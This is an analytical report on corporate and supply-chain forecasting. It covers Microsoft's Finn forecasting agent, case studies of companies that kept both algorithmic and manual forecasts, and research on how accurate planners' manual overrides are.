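The agent checks the data for gaps, outliers and seasonal patterns, then chooses the inputs and models and runs Finn. The language model chooses the set-up, and Finn's forecasting models produce the numbers. After each run, the agent reviews the backtest errors and tries different settings until it reaches the user's accuracy goal, uses up the permitted attempts or has nothing further to try.

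The goal is a weighted MAPE, which divides the total error by the total of the actual values:

$$\text{weighted MAPE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum |A_i - F_i|}{\sum |A_i|}$$

Large months therefore count for more. If a forecast is off by 20 in both December, when sales are 1,000, and January, when they are 100, the ordinary MAPE is 11%, but the weighted one is 40 / 1,100, or 3.6%. That would meet a 5% goal even though January was off by a fifth. An analyst who cares about January needs to check it separately. According to Microsoft's *Best Model Selection*, users can apply their own error measure and pick another model, because Finn saves all the results.

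Repeated attempts make lucky winners more likely. If a mediocre set-up has a 10% chance of meeting the goal by luck, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 27% with three independent attempts and 65% with ten. Real attempts are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but the winning backtest becomes less trustworthy as the user allows more attempts. Microsoft has since added some protection. Finn now checks whether future forecasts look plausible given the history, and according to Microsoft's list of changes, every attempt includes a naive model so that the agent always has a simple forecast to beat.

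Updating is faster because the agent reuses models it has already trained. Tokic reports that this cuts the running time by up to 90%. According to *AI Agent Capabilities*, Microsoft's documentation for the agent, it can search for new models if the error has grown by more than 20% for more than 40% of the forecasts and the user has allowed it. This rule is sensible, but the model behind a baseline can change from one quarter to the next, and an analyst may still be explaining the number by how the previous model worked.

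The explaining skill is meant to solve the trust problem. An analyst asks a question in ordinary English, and the agent plans the steps, writes and runs code, and answers. It can look up forecasts, backtests, settings, data analysis and model summaries, including which inputs matter overall. Microsoft notes that the summaries leave out this overall ranking if an optional add-on is missing, and the documentation does not list a breakdown of individual forecasts by input. Tokic's claim that the skill lets people understand exactly how the model made the forecast therefore seems too strong.

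The agent is better placed to answer "What was the backtest error?" than "Why is March 100?", although a language model can produce a fluent answer to both. A year before the launch, Tokic had raised the possibility that a chatbot would make up the explanation for its own answer. Analysts can guard against this by asking for the figures behind an explanation and checking them against the saved results.

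### Rules in place of overrides

Tokic and Kannan (2026) published version 0.7.0 of *finnts* in August, and development continued through the autumn. One addition lets users bring their judgment into the forecast by describing a business rule, which Finn turns into a model and tests against worked examples. A rule might be that revenue in the month after a price rise equals the average of the last three months plus 2%. Once the user approves the rule, the agent must include it among the candidate models and may not change it.

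Finn compares the rule with the other models and selects the most accurate. When the user updates the forecast, Finn shows the rule's number beside the selected model's, even when the rule was less accurate. An analyst who has added 2% by hand after every price rise could therefore find out whether this ever made the forecast more accurate, which is rarely tested for ordinary overrides.

This only works for judgments that come up repeatedly. A company's first price rise has no past cases to test a rule on, and nobody can write a rule for a phone call from an unhappy customer. In scripts, scheduled jobs and work by coding agents, the software approves rules automatically instead of asking a person.

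### Fusion and a new comparison point in 2026

Microsoft's finance department first used machine learning for forecasting, according to CFO Dive, and Microsoft has since put agents into many parts of finance. In Microsoft's summaries for the 2026 fiscal year, Fusion has become the Revenue Planning Platform. Microsoft's *Revenue Planning Platform* credits the platform with saving 4,000 hours and $15 million a year. At the $1,000 a day that Tokic assumes, 4,000 hours of work cost about $0.5 million, so most of the saving must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the other software the platform replaced. The platform tracks data and versions, which could help a team find out who changed a forecast.

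Microsoft's *AI solution overviews* puts the time saved in quarterly reporting and forecasting at two weeks. That figure covers much more than the commercial forecast, so it can't be added to the 11 days that Commercial Predict saved.

A finance employee built the newest forecasting model on the list by typing requests to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's AI coding assistant. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot Forecasting Model* reports about 98% accuracy for most of more than 15 products, and run times of under two minutes, compared with one to two hours for existing tools. The model backtests itself against actual results, produces ranges and documents its logic in the code. Teams can use its output as "an additional decision signal", which in Tokic's terms is a comparison point and not yet a baseline.

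## A chemical company and an IT company that kept both forecasts

Two multinationals, a chemical company and an information technology company, made comparing the model's forecast with the manual one a working routine, although in Tokic's three phases a project is stuck if the company only ever makes that comparison. In each, a central finance team produced a forecast with an algorithm while the business units kept submitting their own bottom-up forecasts. Headquarters used the central forecast to question the units.

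Lukas Löhlein, Utz Schäffer and Leona Wiegmann compared the two companies in a case study. The full report is *The impact of predictive forecasting on corporate control* (2021), from the accountants' professional bodies AICPA and CIMA. CIMA sponsored the research. The researchers summarised their findings in FM magazine's *How algorithms and human conversations can remove forecasts’ bias perception* (2021). They wanted to know how people come to trust an algorithm's forecast, so their findings are mostly about how staff saw and used the forecasts. The summary gives no figures for forecast error at either company.

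Both companies thought they needed the units' forecasts. The units know about extraordinary events and structural changes that past data don't reflect, and some of what they know is too recent or too hard to put into words to be built into a model. But headquarters had reason not to rely on the units alone, because managers may slant their forecasts.

### Why business units hide surpluses and then shortfalls

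A unit's forecast influences how headquarters treats the unit. According to Löhlein and colleagues, this tempts managers to withhold good news early in the year and bad news later. Early on, a manager who expects to beat the target may not say so, to avoid giving up resources and to keep a reserve in case something goes wrong in December. Later, a manager who expects to miss the target may not report the shortfall, because doing so invites senior managers to step in and the manager often believes that some fairly simple action will fix the problem first.

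Suppose a unit has a revenue target of 100 for the year (the figures are invented).

| Month | What the manager expects | What the unit submits | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 106 | 100 | 105 |
| September | 94 | 99 | 95 |

The unit's forecast is 6 lower than the manager really expects in February and 5 higher in September, an average of only 0.5 too low. A company that checks for bias over the whole year would find almost none, although the same check would detect the steadier optimism that researchers have measured in demand forecasts. To detect the unit's bias, the company has to compare February forecasts with other February forecasts.

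The manager in September may sincerely expect to reach 99. If a promotion could bring in another 5, the unit could submit 94 and add the promotion as an initiative, with a start date and a probability. Submitting 99 hides both the shortfall and the plan for dealing with it.

A manager who has a forecasting model can still be tempted to fit the forecast to a target. The consulting firm Deloitte describes a hypothetical manager who has already accepted a target higher than the model's forecast. Approving that forecast would mean admitting the target is too high, so he returns to his manual method, enters the target and works backwards to a forecast.

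*Analytical debiasing of corporate cash flow forecasts* reports correctable biases in the forecasts of every business division at one international corporation, covering 34 subsidiaries. Statistical corrections made the forecasts more accurate. The biases don't prove that managers were gaming the forecasts, since an honest bad habit can be just as regular. If managers are gaming them, a correction may stop working once they notice it. A unit that learns that headquarters adds 5 to its number every February can submit 95 when it wants the final forecast to be 100. A central forecast that uses only past results is harder to game, because a manager can't change last year's sales by submitting a different forecast.

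Another remedy is to track forecast accuracy. In FM magazine's *Improving forecasting for 2023 and beyond*, a former head of corporate planning at a large global bank describes adding each unit's long-run forecast accuracy to the scorecard that went to the chief executive. Differences between forecast and result fell by more than half. But units can also raise their score by steering the result towards the forecast, for instance by holding December's orders back until January, so we can't tell from the lower error how much of the improvement came from more honest forecasting.

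### A gap that someone has to explain

When a unit's forecast is the only one, finance has to show that it is wrong, using information that comes mostly from the unit. At the chemical company, the central forecast shifted the burden of proof to the units, which had to justify any deviation from it. Löhlein and colleagues found that discussions became more efficient and effective, and that problems surfaced earlier, so the company could act sooner.

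In the February example, finance would ask what the unit knows that makes its forecast 5 lower than the central one. The manager might show a letter from a customer who is closing a plant, which explains 3 of the difference. Finance may accept the remaining 2 without an explanation, but it now knows how much it is taking on trust. The conversation is also useful if the central forecast is wrong, because the letter is private information that the model's data did not include.

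Finance can ask more about a forecast with separate figures for existing customers, new customers and price changes than about a single total of 100. In *The folly of forecasting*, Brüggen, Grabner and Sedatole studied a manufacturer that similarly split its demand forecasts by source of demand. Strategic Finance's *Demand forecasts in organizational planning* explains the reasoning that sales managers will do less to bias the forecast in order to influence production if production planners can see the separate parts.

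The central forecast only exposes gaming when its data at least partly reflect what the manager knows. Suppose a manager expects 106 because of a contract the unit signed last week, but submits 100. The model's data do not include the contract, so the central forecast might also be 100. The two forecasts would then match, and nobody would question the manager's number. The fashion company's regression test had the same limitation.

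Finance also has to decide how large a gap between the two forecasts needs explaining. If it asks for an explanation whenever a unit's forecast falls outside the model's 80% prediction interval, it will sometimes question accurate forecasts, because actual results fall outside that interval one time in five even when the model is working properly. If 50 units submitted forecasts that exactly matched their eventual results, about ten would have to justify them.

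A manager can avoid an argument by submitting a number close to the central forecast, but the company then loses the private information it kept the bottom-up forecast to obtain. The company can guard against this simply by collecting the units' forecasts before showing them the central one.

### Putting what the units know into the central forecast

The IT company's central forecasters talked about the future with people in the business units and elsewhere at headquarters, in formal and informal meetings, and worked what they learned into the algorithm's calculations. Löhlein and colleagues found that this dialogue was essential for convincing people at headquarters that the forecast was neutral. The forecasters could then challenge the units' bottom-up forecasts and hold the units to their targets. Because the company was rather centralised, it also used the differences between the two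 forecasts to work out at corporate level what to do about a likely shortfall.

At the IT company, people came to accept the forecast as neutral after the forecasters had added what managers told them. This is slightly odd, because people usually argue that an algorithm is neutral because it works from past data and ignores managers' opinions.

This way of working may still have been sensible. Someone who talks to ten people can discount the one with a reason to exaggerate, and nobody should trust a forecast that ignores a product withdrawal the whole company knows about. But the study's evidence is about whether people thought the forecast was unbiased, and only a comparison with actual results could show whether they were right.

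Anything the forecasters add to the model's number is an override, even if everyone still calls the result the algorithm's forecast. The override can get lost in the total as easily as it did in Microsoft's old spreadsheets.

The forecasters' position was also awkward, because they used their forecast to hold the units to targets. The Association for Financial Professionals' *Seven ways finance can counter forecast bias* recommends having an independent group run the forecast and keeping the forecast separate from the decisions based on it. The IT company's central team was roughly independent, but a team that has to push units towards a target may come to prefer a high central forecast, just as the units have reasons to prefer other numbers.

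### How much agreement between the forecasts proves

The conversations at the IT company had another drawback, because a central forecast that includes what the units believe is no longer an independent check on the units.

Suppose the model forecasts 96 for a unit, while the unit forecasts 104 because a salesperson expects an order worth 8. The central forecasters talk to the unit, find the order plausible and add 6, which raises their forecast to 102 and shrinks the gap from 8 to 2. A CFO who sees 102 and 104 will probably conclude that two different methods roughly agree, but both numbers depend on the salesperson's belief about that order. If the order falls through and revenue is 96, both forecasts are too high for the same reason. The original gap of 8 would have prompted someone to ask about the order.

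We can put this more generally. Suppose that the errors of both forecasts average zero and have the same standard deviation $s$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. Then

$$\text{spread of the gap} = s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

$$\text{spread of the error of the two forecasts' average} = s\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

where "spread" again means the standard deviation. With $s = 4$, the results are as follows.

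| Correlation between the errors | Spread of the gap | Spread of the average's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

With the higher correlation, the two forecasts are typically less than half as far apart, but their average is about a third less accurate. Someone who judged the forecasts by how closely they agreed would therefore prefer the pair with the less accurate average.

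This calculation assumes that the conversations don't improve either forecast, which is too pessimistic. If they cut the standard deviation of each forecast's errors from 4 to 3, and the correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation of the average's error is again 2.8. The central forecast is then clearly better than before, but averaging it with the units' forecast hardly helps any more, and the company has lost most of its ability to catch a shared mistake.

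Companies can use the central forecast both ways if they save both versions of it. In the example, finance would compare the unit's 104 with the model's original 96, ask about the order, and only then use 102 as its best estimate. It could also later calculate the forecast value added. If revenue turned out to be 101, the conversation would have cut the error from 5 to 1.

Even the original 96 may not be fully independent. If the model uses the sales pipeline, it relies on figures entered by the unit's own sales staff, so an optimistic salesperson can raise both forecasts without talking to anyone at headquarters. A model that uses only past revenue and outside market data might be a little less accurate but a better check.

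### Who gets people to trust the central forecast

Schnegg and Möller (2022), in *Strategies for data analytics projects in business performance forecasting*, studied how companies start such forecasts and why many do not last. They interviewed seven people at six large companies based in Europe, two at the telecoms company and one at each of the others, for about an hour each. Most of the projects involved controllers, the finance staff who handle a company's planning, forecasting and internal reporting.

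| Company | What the model forecast | First aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemCo (chemicals) | Company results, monthly and yearly | Save work | Success |
| SoftCo (software) | Travel expenses | Save work | Success |
| TechCo (semiconductors) | Short-term sales | Better information | Success |
| FoodCo (food and drink) | Sales of new and updated products | Better information | Still open |
| TelCo (telecoms) | Digital revenue | Both at once | Abandoned |
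| InduCo (industrial) | Incoming orders | Both at once | Worked at first, then lost its funding |

The companies' first aims correspond to the three patterns that Schnegg and Möller identify. Companies that started by saving work could later pursue better accuracy and insight, and companies that started with better information could later pursue savings. The two that pursued all of these aims at once achieved none of them. This makes sense, because a team with one modest aim can show that it has met that aim before asking for more support. But there are only two companies in each pattern, and one of the six results was still open.

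ChemCo is the most detailed example of building trust in an automated forecast. More than 1,000 employees worked on its mostly manual forecast every month. In 2017, the head of corporate controlling ran the model's forecast alongside the divisions' forecasts and found that it was usually more accurate than any single division's, and more accurate for the group as a whole. The team built a screen that compared the two forecasts and showed which effects had driven each month's results. The head controller said this had turned a "black box" into a "grey box" and made people readier to accept the tool. Staff had reason to be wary, because ChemCo had told them it intended to cut its finance workforce by 30% to 50% within ten years.

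For 2019, ChemCo planned to stop asking the divisions for forecasts. It would start from the machine's number and ask them only for deviations and unexpected events. In Tokic's terms, the model would change from a comparison point to the baseline. This would save a great deal of work but leave no separate bottom-up forecast to compare with the central one. If a division reported nothing, headquarters could not tell whether it had checked the number and agreed or had not looked.

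Schnegg and Möller argue that a leading controller is central to a project's success because this person can bring together three groups. Top managers want a financial benefit, the model's builders need to know what would make users' work easier, and users have to believe that the model will help them. At InduCo, where 1,600 people worked on the manual forecast each month, data scientists led the project and expected the divisional controllers to get people using it. Once the system was running, nobody took responsibility for it or would pay to maintain it.

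The evidence for the controller's role is weaker than the argument for it. Controllers started and ran the TelCo project, which failed because they could not convince top management of its value. A data scientist led the successful SoftCo project, but worked in the finance department and involved controllers from the beginning. Schnegg and Möller conclude that TelCo's controllers did not really lead, but that verdict is much easier to reach after a project has failed. ChemCo is the only clear case of a head controller creating trust, and the account comes from that controller.

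InduCo had hoped to use employees' written comments on orders as an input, but most employees had never written any because nobody required them to. This helps explain why the IT company's forecasters had to talk to people. TechCo had five years of quarterly figures, or 20 data points, with a merger in the middle. Its manager would have liked 100 points, but the company hadn't existed long enough to have that many. TechCo offered the model's result as an extra signal beside the existing forecast. That seems about right for a model with so little history, and it would be unfair to make a unit justify every departure from it.

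SoftCo was the only one of the six that had completely replaced its manual forecast. That is probably easy to do for travel expenses, since few managers have a revenue target or bonus that depends on them.

The two studies may have covered some of the same companies. Both included a chemical multinational and a software or IT multinational, and both disguised the companies' identities. ChemCo therefore should not count as independent confirmation of what happened at the other study's chemical company.

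### Finance teams that run both forecasts now

Companies still run two forecasts for a time to win people over. NeuGroup's *FP&A Leap* (2026) reports on a meeting of FP&A heads who belong to NeuGroup, a network for finance executives. Some were showing business leaders the automated and traditional forecasts side by side for several quarters. One member had automated forecasts for the whole profit and loss statement except the cost of goods sold, and said they came within about 2% of the results. At the most advanced companies, some business units still made forecasts with hundreds of human interventions. These are members' own accounts, and NeuGroup does not name the companies.

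One member started with the drivers that business leaders were used to seeing, even though the model could forecast accurately without some of them. This probably makes the forecast easier to accept, but it can also mislead leaders about what the forecast depends on.

A company may also keep both forecasts after comparing them. In FM magazine's *Using technology to improve forecasting* (2019), an unnamed technology company ran a machine-learning revenue forecast alongside its traditional one for seven quarters, then kept the machine-learning forecast as a benchmark for its analysts. According to the article, the work needed for a quarterly forecast fell from 16,000 workdays to four. The 16,000 figure looks too high, because it would mean that all 800 analysts spent 20 full workdays on each forecast, although the whole process took at most three weeks.

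Showing people a model's track record may make them trust it too much. Ertel (2025), in *Three Essays on Effects of Predictive Analytics on Planning and Decision-Making*, tested two ways of describing a sales forecast in a laboratory experiment. Telling participants about the model's technical forecasting skill always made them find the forecast more credible, even when it did not deserve the extra trust. Telling them how stable the underlying data were did more to match their trust to the forecast's actual accuracy. A screen like ChemCo's could therefore also show how predictable each division's results are, so that people trust the model more for a steady business than for a volatile one.

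Many finance teams do not yet use analytics in forecasting as much as these two companies. Landagaray and Ciampi (2025) conducted 16 interviews to find out why management accountants still made limited use of it.

Some practitioners reject keeping two forecasts. An article from FP&A Trends argues that finance and the business should agree on a single forecast that they own jointly, and that having several "is not an option". Having two does create a problem, because managers can quote whichever number suits them. But agreeing on one number in a meeting does not end the disagreement, and it may be impossible to find out afterwards how large it was.

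## Four supply-chain companies and the accuracy of overrides

Neither Microsoft nor the companies that kept two forecasts have published figures showing whether overrides improved on the model's baseline. Better evidence comes from demand planning, where a company with a few hundred products can compare the baseline, final forecast and actual sales for each product every month.

Robert Fildes of Lancaster University and Paul Goodwin of the University of Bath collected such records from four companies based in Britain: an international food company, a subsidiary of an American drug company, a maker of own-label cleaning products and a nationwide retailer. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) summarised the results for practitioners in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. With Michael Lawrence and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos, they gave the statistical detail in a working paper, *Producing more efficient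 demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), and later in a journal article, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009).

The four companies forecast sales in much the same way. At the start of each month, or each week at the retailer, software produced a baseline forecast for every product from that product's past sales, using exponential smoothing or a similarly simple method. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to review the baselines and agree on final forecasts. They brought promotion plans, weather forecasts, stock figures and news from customers. The researchers sat in on meetings, interviewed the forecasters and collected 66,068 records, each with a baseline, a final forecast and the actual sales for the next month or week.

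| Company | Records | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company | 5,165 | 63% |
| Food company | 2,360 | 92% |
| Cleaning products | 2,803 | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group | 12,400 | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group | 43,340 | 8% |

Fildes and Goodwin put the average share of forecasts overridden at 75%, which roughly fits the three manufacturers. Across all four companies, planners overrode 19% of the forecasts, because the retailer supplied most of the records and changed few of its forecasts.

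The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to handle every week, so they could hardly have changed many more than they did. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. Many overrides were tiny, and Fildes and Goodwin suspected that planners made some of them just to show they were doing their job. A consultant told the two researchers that meetings tend to change more of the forecasts discussed early, because people tire and accept the later ones.

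### Raising a forecast and lowering it

At the three manufacturers, overrides cut the MAPE of the adjusted forecasts by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Planners did much better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. The table gives the errors that Fildes and colleagues report in the working paper, with the forecast value added in the last column.

| What planners did | Forecasts | Naive forecast | Baseline | Final forecast | Value added |
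|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 4,013 | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% | −10.5 |
| Lowered it | 3,392 | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% | +20.3 |
| Left it alone | 3,174 | 37.5% | 60.5% | 60.5% | 0 |

For the forecasts that planners raised, the software's baseline was almost 11 points better than a naive forecast, and the overrides cancelled nearly all of that advantage. Weighting the two kinds of override by their numbers gives the published average:

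$$\frac{3{,}392 \times 20.3 - 4{,}013 \times 10.5}{7{,}405} \approx 3.6$$

If the companies had banned upward overrides and kept the downward ones, the average improvement across the 7,405 forecasts that planners changed would have been about 9 points, roughly two and a half times the 3.6 points they achieved. The 3,392 lowered forecasts would still have improved by an average of 20.3 points, while the 4,013 raised ones would have stayed at their baselines (3,392 × 20.3 / 7,405 ≈ 9.3). Fildes and Goodwin put the improvement under such a ban at over 20 points, but that figure covers only the lowered forecasts.

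A ban looks less attractive when error is measured by the median. Upward overrides slightly reduced the median error of the raised forecasts, from 20.2% to 17.6%, but a small number of very bad overrides drove up the average.

MAPE also penalizes forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low. If a planner leaves a forecast at 100 and sales reach 200, the error is 50%. If the planner raises it to 200 and sales stay at 100, the error is 100%, although both forecasts missed by 100 units. A company that banned upward overrides because of their MAPE could run out of stock during promotions. Fildes and Goodwin thought a ban was unrealistic for most companies, and advised planners to raise forecasts with more care and better market information.

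The manufacturers' planners were fairly good at spotting which forecasts to raise. The median baseline for these forecasts was 9.8% below actual sales, and the median after the override was 9.4% above, so planners had typically raised forecasts about twice as much as they should have. Their downward overrides were close to the ideal size, moving the median forecast from 14.0% too high to 2.2% too low.

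Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism. Planners estimating the effect of a promotion hear about it from colleagues in sales and marketing, who are usually enthusiastic, whereas people seem to judge bad news more soberly. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because none of the four companies kept useful records of why planners made their overrides. (In a separate survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies did.) According to the working paper, the drug company preferred to forecast too high, so some of the excess there may have been deliberate.

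The forecasts that planners left alone had the highest average error of all, 60.5%, but their median error was only 13.6%, so a few of these baselines must have been very inaccurate. A naive forecast would have avoided some of the worst errors, which suggests that the planners overlooked evidence in the latest sales figure that the baseline was wrong. Forecast value added does not count these missed corrections against the planners, because it is zero when a forecast is unchanged.

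### When an override goes the wrong way

Fildes and Goodwin illustrate the most harmful kind of override, one in the wrong direction, with a planner who raises a baseline of 600 units to 650 when actual sales turn out to be 580. The baseline's error is 20 / 580, or 3.4%, and the final forecast's is 70 / 580, or 12.1%. The forecast value added is −8.6 points, which is the 50-unit override as a percentage of sales. An override in the wrong direction always adds its full size to the error, so larger, more confident overrides do more harm.

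Getting the direction right isn't enough either. If sales had been 615, the planner would have been right to expect more than 600, but the error would still have grown from 15 units to 35. An override helps only if sales end up closer to the new number than to the old one. For a baseline $B$ and a final forecast $F$ above it, that means

$$\text{actual sales} > \frac{B + F}{2}$$

In the example, sales have to exceed 625. A planner who raises the forecast by too little always improves it, while one who raises it by too much may or may not. The next table shows how often each outcome occurred at the manufacturers and by how many percentage points it changed the average error.

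| Outcome | Share of upward overrides | Change in error | Share of downward overrides | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not far enough | 34% | −16 | 47% | −47 |
| Right direction, too far | 32% | +8 | 25% | −15 |
| Wrong direction | 34% | +44 | 28% | +11 |

Even when planners lowered the forecast, they moved it the wrong way in more than a quarter of cases, but those mistakes reduced accuracy much less than mistaken increases did. One reason is that downward overrides were smaller, averaging 22% of the baseline compared with 58% for upward ones. Another is that MAPE penalizes forecasts more heavily when they are too high.

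Planners might have made some overrides in the wrong direction because they got the month of a promotion wrong, in which case the expected sales would arrive later. The researchers looked for this pattern and did not find it. In the month after an override in the wrong direction, 33% of the manufacturers' overrides were wrong again, and so were 43% of the upward ones.

Larger overrides were more often in the right direction. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger half of upward overrides were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For downward overrides, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that large changes take courage, because senior managers will notice if they go wrong, so planners make them only when they have reliable information and otherwise hedge with small ones.

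### The retailer's stock levels

The retailer's upward overrides raised the MAPE from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were either too large or in the wrong direction. Yet the company was large and its forecasters spent a lot of time on these changes, so Fildes and Goodwin wondered what the forecasters were trying to do.

The forecasters turned out to be estimating how much stock the retailer needed. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550, because that would be enough stock in all but the most extreme weeks. Suppose 500 is the best forecast and actual sales follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 39 units. Stocking 550 units would then meet demand in about nine weeks out of ten, but as a forecast, 550 would miss actual sales by 54 units on average, compared with 31 for the software's 500.

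The share of overrides in the wrong direction fits this explanation. Sales fell below the baseline after 51% of the retailer's upward overrides, about what we would expect if the forecasters were adding a safety margin to products whose baselines were already right. The median baseline error for those products was zero.

So the MAPE was an unfair test, but the retailer still had a problem. The forecasters called their numbers forecasts, and a colleague in finance or purchasing could easily have taken 550 as expected sales and added another margin on top. Nor had anyone worked out how large the margin should be. The standard method compares the cost of being one unit short, $c_s$, with the cost of having one unit left over, $c_o$, and stocks enough to meet demand with probability

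$$\frac{c_s}{c_s + c_o}$$

If a missed sale costs 9 and an unsold unit costs 1, the retailer should stock enough to have a 90% chance of meeting demand, which is 550 units. If both cost the same, the chance should be 50% and the stock level 500. The forecasters were weighing these costs by intuition while also allowing for promotions, and they combined everything into one number. Fildes and Goodwin advise estimating the most likely demand first and adding the margin as a separate step.

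Other forecasters confuse the two as well. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, ran an experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants forecast too high when they knew that the company wanted to avoid running out of stock, and more so during promotions. Participants in an earlier experiment, which the paper describes, did the same even when they were told to forecast the most likely demand and earned more for smaller errors.

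### Correcting the overrides

The working paper also tests whether the companies could have made better use of their planners' judgment. The researchers used roughly the first 80% of the data to work out any corrections and the rest to test them. The results for the manufacturers' test period, which had 639 upward and 720 downward overrides, were as follows:

| MAPE in the test period | Upward overrides | Downward overrides |
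|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.3% | 52.6% |
| Final forecast as the planners left it | 42.5% | 29.8% |
| Without the smaller half of the overrides | 45.1% | 36.0% |
| Without half of those in the wrong direction | 35.0% | 28.6% |
| With overrides reweighted by a formula | 32.9% | 28.6% |

Cancelling the smaller overrides increased the average error for both upward and downward overrides. This conflicts a little with the 2007 article, which warns that small overrides may damage accuracy. The better argument against small overrides is that they take too much time, such as when eight people meet to change a forecast from 600 to 605.

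Cancelling half of the overrides that went in the wrong direction was bound to improve accuracy. The researchers identified these overrides after seeing the sales figures, so the result shows only how much better market information could have helped.

A company could actually use the formula. It has the form

$$\text{corrected forecast} = a \times \text{baseline} + b \times \text{override}$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from the company's own past overrides, with separate values for upward and downward ones. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ (invented values), a baseline of 600 and an override of +50 give a corrected forecast of 620. Planners who always go too far get a low $b$, and planners who judge the effect correctly get a $b$ near 1.

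The formula made little difference to downward overrides at the manufacturers, because the planners had already weighed their information almost perfectly. For upward overrides it removed most of the damage, bringing the MAPE back to about that of the baseline. The median error fell to 18.9%, against 21.0% for the baseline, so the upward overrides contained some real information as well as exaggeration. As with the corrections to business units' forecasts, planners who know about the formula can defeat it by exaggerating more. They may also put less effort into a number that a computer will change.

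### What 147,000 forecasts show

These four companies supplied data from 2003 to 2005, and their software was poor even by the standards of the time. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) provides the best current evidence. It applies the same analysis to publicly available data on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies.

Overrides improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products. Upward overrides were again more likely to make the forecast worse, and downward ones usually improved it, especially when large. The difference between upward and downward overrides therefore doesn't depend on one set of companies, although two of the three researchers also ran the original study.

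Results varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, quoting an earlier version of the analysis, report improvements in forecast value added ranging from 16.5% to 84.4%. These percentages seem to be shares of products. So a company can't tell from the overall average whether its own planners help, and has to measure their effect itself.

Goodwin gives a harsher summary in a 2025 farewell article for Foresight, the practitioners' journal that published the 2007 study. He writes that the overrides significantly reduced accuracy, particularly when they were upward. This can be true even if forecasts improved for just over half of the products, provided that the rest worsened by more in total. The manufacturers' upward overrides had the same pattern, with a better median and a worse average.

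In their 2025 analysis, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, which is the most awkward finding for defenders of overrides. Forecasters seemed to react to other things, which in the earlier version of the study included the current baseline, the last forecast error and their own previous override. One override tended to prompt another in the same direction, so a planner who raised a forecast in March was likely to raise it again in April, whether or not there was any news.

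None of the six datasets included the planners' reasons, however, so the researchers had to infer what planners knew from what happened to sales. If a planner heard of a large order that the customer later cancelled, the override looks as if it had no basis.

They suggest correcting for bias statistically, which improved the planners' forecasts in the pooled data, as the formula had at the manufacturers. Fildes and Goodwin's older advice also still applies. They told companies to record a reason for every override, review the most important products first, and investigate large errors without looking for someone to blame. They also wanted planners to give the software more history. One company used no data older than three years because "back then the trends were different", a belief it had apparently never tested, and some statistical methods were given only six months of sales data.

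### Overrides of machine-learning forecasts

Planners at the four companies could improve on the software's forecasts fairly easily, because the software used only past sales. Promotions were the main reason for overrides at three of the four. A modern machine-learning model can take planned promotions, prices, holidays and the weather as inputs, so a planner who overrides it for a promotion may be counting the promotion's effect twice.

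In another invented example, a product will sell 700 units because of a promotion. Simple smoothing forecasts 600, and the planner adds 50 for the promotion, which reduces the error from 100 to 50. A machine-learning model that has the promotion in its data forecasts 690. If the planner, with the same knowledge, adds 50 to that forecast, the error rises from 10 to 40.

This suggests that upward overrides would do worse on a good machine-learning baseline than they did at the manufacturers. Downward overrides would probably lose some of their advantage too. At the manufacturers, they reduced error by 20 points on baselines with an average error of 47%, and an override can't remove more error than the baseline has.

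Fahimnia and colleagues summarise two experiments on promotions with contrasting results. Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes (2023) found that forecasters who worked with models built for promotions often misread the information, made excessive overrides and reduced accuracy. De Baets and Harvey (2020) found that when forecasters received the best possible statistical forecast, which fully included the effects of promotions, their biases almost disappeared and their random error fell by 20%. The results may depend on whether people understand what the model has already included, but the summaries don't show whether this explains the difference.

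Machine learning often produces a better baseline. In the M5 competition, in which teams forecast sales at Walmart, all of the 50 best methods used it, and a student with little forecasting experience built the winner. But the M5 compared only models and included no planners' overrides, so it doesn't show what a person could have added. Good results also aren't guaranteed. Nicolas Vandeput, who runs the supply-chain firm SupChains, organised a competition in 2024 to forecast sales for online vendors, and surprisingly few entrants beat a naive forecast, according to the editor of Foresight.

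Vandeput would let people change a machine-learning forecast only to account for something the model has no data on. At a 2024 panel discussion published by Lokad, a French supply-chain software company, Vandeput gave the example of a customer who phones to say they won't be ordering this month. The planner should enter that, and the company should track whether such overrides improve accuracy. Planners at the four companies had much more freedom and could change anything that looked odd.

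It also assumes that planners know what is in the model. A planner who sees a forecast of 690 needs to know whether it includes the effect of the promotion, and a breakdown by Shapley values next to the number could show that.

Goodwin wrote in 2025 that few companies had adopted machine-learning methods and that spreadsheets still seemed to be the most common forecasting software. Sven Crone of Lancaster University, who also runs a forecasting company, told the panel that about half of the audience at a recent practitioners' conference had tried AI in a pilot project, compared with between 5% and 10% ten years earlier. He said that as many projects failed as succeeded. According to Foresight, the computer maker HP combines machine-learning forecasts with human insight for 18,000 products in more than 170 countries.

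### Is a more accurate forecast worth money?

So far, this report has measured overrides by accuracy. Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, argues that accuracy is the wrong test for a business. Conor Doherty was head of communication at Lokad, which sells software that makes stock decisions automatically. The company therefore gains if customers stop making manual overrides and stop measuring them, but the arguments still deserve an answer.

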